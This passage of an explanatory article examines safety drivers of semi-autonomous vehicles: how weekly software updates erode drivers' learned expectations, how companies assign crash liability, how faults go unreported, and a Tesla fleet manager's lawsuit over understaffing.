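Former Tesla office workers describe the same unevenness. Reuters (2026) interviewed one engineer and nine people who had labelled video from cars using Tesla's driver assistance. They said that with each update, some behaviour improved and some got worse. One former employee said the distance between driver interventions, which the company displayed on large screens, went up and down "like the stock market". Tesla didn't respond to Reuters' detailed questions. The labellers were not safety drivers and saw only the clips managers assigned them, but they could compare many more drives than any one driver could.

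*Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) is based on interviews with 17 users of Tesla's system. The researchers stopped recruiting partly because software updates could mean that participants were no longer describing the same system.

If a company updates its software every week, the driver who needed a year to get to know the car would have met about 50 versions in that time. Such a driver learns how the software usually behaves, which can mislead them about the latest version. Suppose the old version handled a certain zebra crossing perfectly 200 times but was poor at roundabouts, so the driver relaxes at the crossing and concentrates at roundabouts. If the new version handles roundabouts well but the crossing badly, an experienced driver may be worse prepared than a newcomer with no expectations.

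Companies can reduce this risk by running both versions on the same recordings and listing where their planned paths differ most. Drivers could study that list before the first shift and practise the worst cases on a track. The list would be incomplete, but better than a rough idea. Chu and colleagues found that companies usually gave less attention to drivers' understanding of the software after the novice period.

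### Who takes the blame

Like Wayve's drivers in London, the Chinese safety drivers were legally responsible for the car even when the software was driving. If the software broke a traffic law, the driver lost points on their licence. One driver said the company paid some compensation but couldn't give the points back. Losing them is serious for somebody who has always driven for a living.

Eight of the 26 drivers said their employer could punish or dismiss them for an accident, and two-thirds thought their company's way of assigning responsibility was unfair. At one company, an experienced driver who had trained a newcomer was responsible for the newcomer's accidents.

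Some companies accepted full responsibility for any crash that happened while the software was driving without human interference. This gives a driver who expects a crash a reason to keep their hands off the wheel. The drivers said they would take over anyway, though one added that they didn't know what their colleagues would do. Another pointed out that a driver who takes over becomes part of the accident, while a driver who doesn't has failed at their job.

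A fairer rule would judge whether the driver was watching and followed their training, whatever the outcome. One company came close to this when it reduced drivers' responsibility for crashes under software control unless they had been distracted, asleep or using a phone. Such a rule also makes it safer for drivers to report near misses, whereas a zero-tolerance policy on accidents discourages them from reporting.

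### Problems that don't reach the engineers

When drivers reported a fault, they liked seeing the engineers fix it. But one said their car kept making the same mistake at the same junction long after several reports. Others kept quiet because they lacked technical knowledge. One waited until they were certain before sharing a suspicion, and another avoided asking the boss simple questions for fear of looking incompetent. If drivers report only what they are certain of, the company will miss early signs of trouble, so it should ask them for their suspicions after every shift.

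Safety drivers can also end up doing some of the engineer's work. One driver said that the engineer was often too busy to do everything during tests and taught them some code so they could help adjust the program. If this happens while the car is moving, the engineer is adding to the driver's work instead of reducing it.

A study by the outsourcing company TaskUs treats operators' wellbeing and safety performance as connected, and proposes a framework to improve both. A 2026 lawsuit against Tesla concerns the wellbeing of Javier Medrano, who ran the company's test fleet in Houston. Medrano says Tesla dismissed him for raising safety concerns, according to Engadget's *Fired Tesla manager says Full Self-Driving cars were 'rolling hazards'*. He says he was responsible for 38 safety operators, although a Tesla director had set a baseline of one manager for every 15.

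The Next Web reports that the operators worked in three shifts and Medrano was their only manager. He says that when a test car crashed at 2.05 am, he answered the phone while still asleep and gave the operator bad advice. The next day he told human resources that he couldn't remember the call, and a representative allegedly suggested setting his phone to "Do Not Disturb".

These allegations come from a manager who wants his job back and compensation, and his exhaustion would not prove that the operators were supervising the cars badly. But his duties included reviewing clips of their driving and riding along every week, the kind of checking that Uber neglected before the Tempe crash. Spending one hour a week on each operator would have taken him 38 hours, before he dealt with any crashes.
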